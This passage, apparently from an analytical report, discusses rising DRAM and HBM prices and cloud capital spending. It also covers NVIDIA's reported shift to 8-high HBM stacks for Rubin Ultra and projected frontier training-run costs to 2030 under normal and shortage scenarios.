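Prices of ordinary memory may level off sooner. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly increases of 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2026 and 0 to 5 percent in the second half of 2027. Over all of 2027, the price of ordinary memory would rise 8 to 31 percent, while the average price of HBM would more than double.

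Expensive memory leaves less money for everything else. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will account for 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total spending rises by half. By these figures, their spending on everything else would fall by about 9 percent.

Chip makers are responding to rising memory costs by considering less memory for each accelerator. TrendForce reported in August that NVIDIA was considering stacks of 8 chips instead of 12 for Rubin Ultra but had not yet decided. By September, NVIDIA was reportedly leaning toward 8 (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). The smaller stacks would cost 10 to 20 percent more per gigabyte, because each stack needs its own base chip (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단'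 검토*), but 20 to 27 percent less per stack.

With 8-chip stacks, the same supply of memory chips is enough for 50 percent more accelerators. If memory limits the number of accelerators, developers as a group would get 50 percent more compute, which would lower the excess loss of a well-balanced run by about 7 percent. A frontier dense run would lose little from having a third less memory on each accelerator, because its training state takes only a few percent of the cluster's memory. Serving costs may rise, however, because holding a very large model would take more accelerators. TrendForce says NVIDIA's main aim for Rubin Ultra is faster memory, with selling more units second, so the move to smaller stacks is only weak evidence that buyers value compute over capacity.

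The price of memory can limit a run even when its training state fits easily. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Matsuoka (2026) estimates that memory makes up 40 to 50 percent of the cost of an accelerator's parts. Matsuoka assumes that the compute of frontier runs will grow 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of a FLOP will fall by 25 percent a year if memory prices return to normal from 2028 but only 10 percent a year if the shortage lasts until 2030. The cost of a frontier run would then rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030 with normal prices, or $38 billion with a continued shortage. A developer with a fixed budget would get about half as much compute in the shortage case, and its excess loss would be about 14 percent higher.
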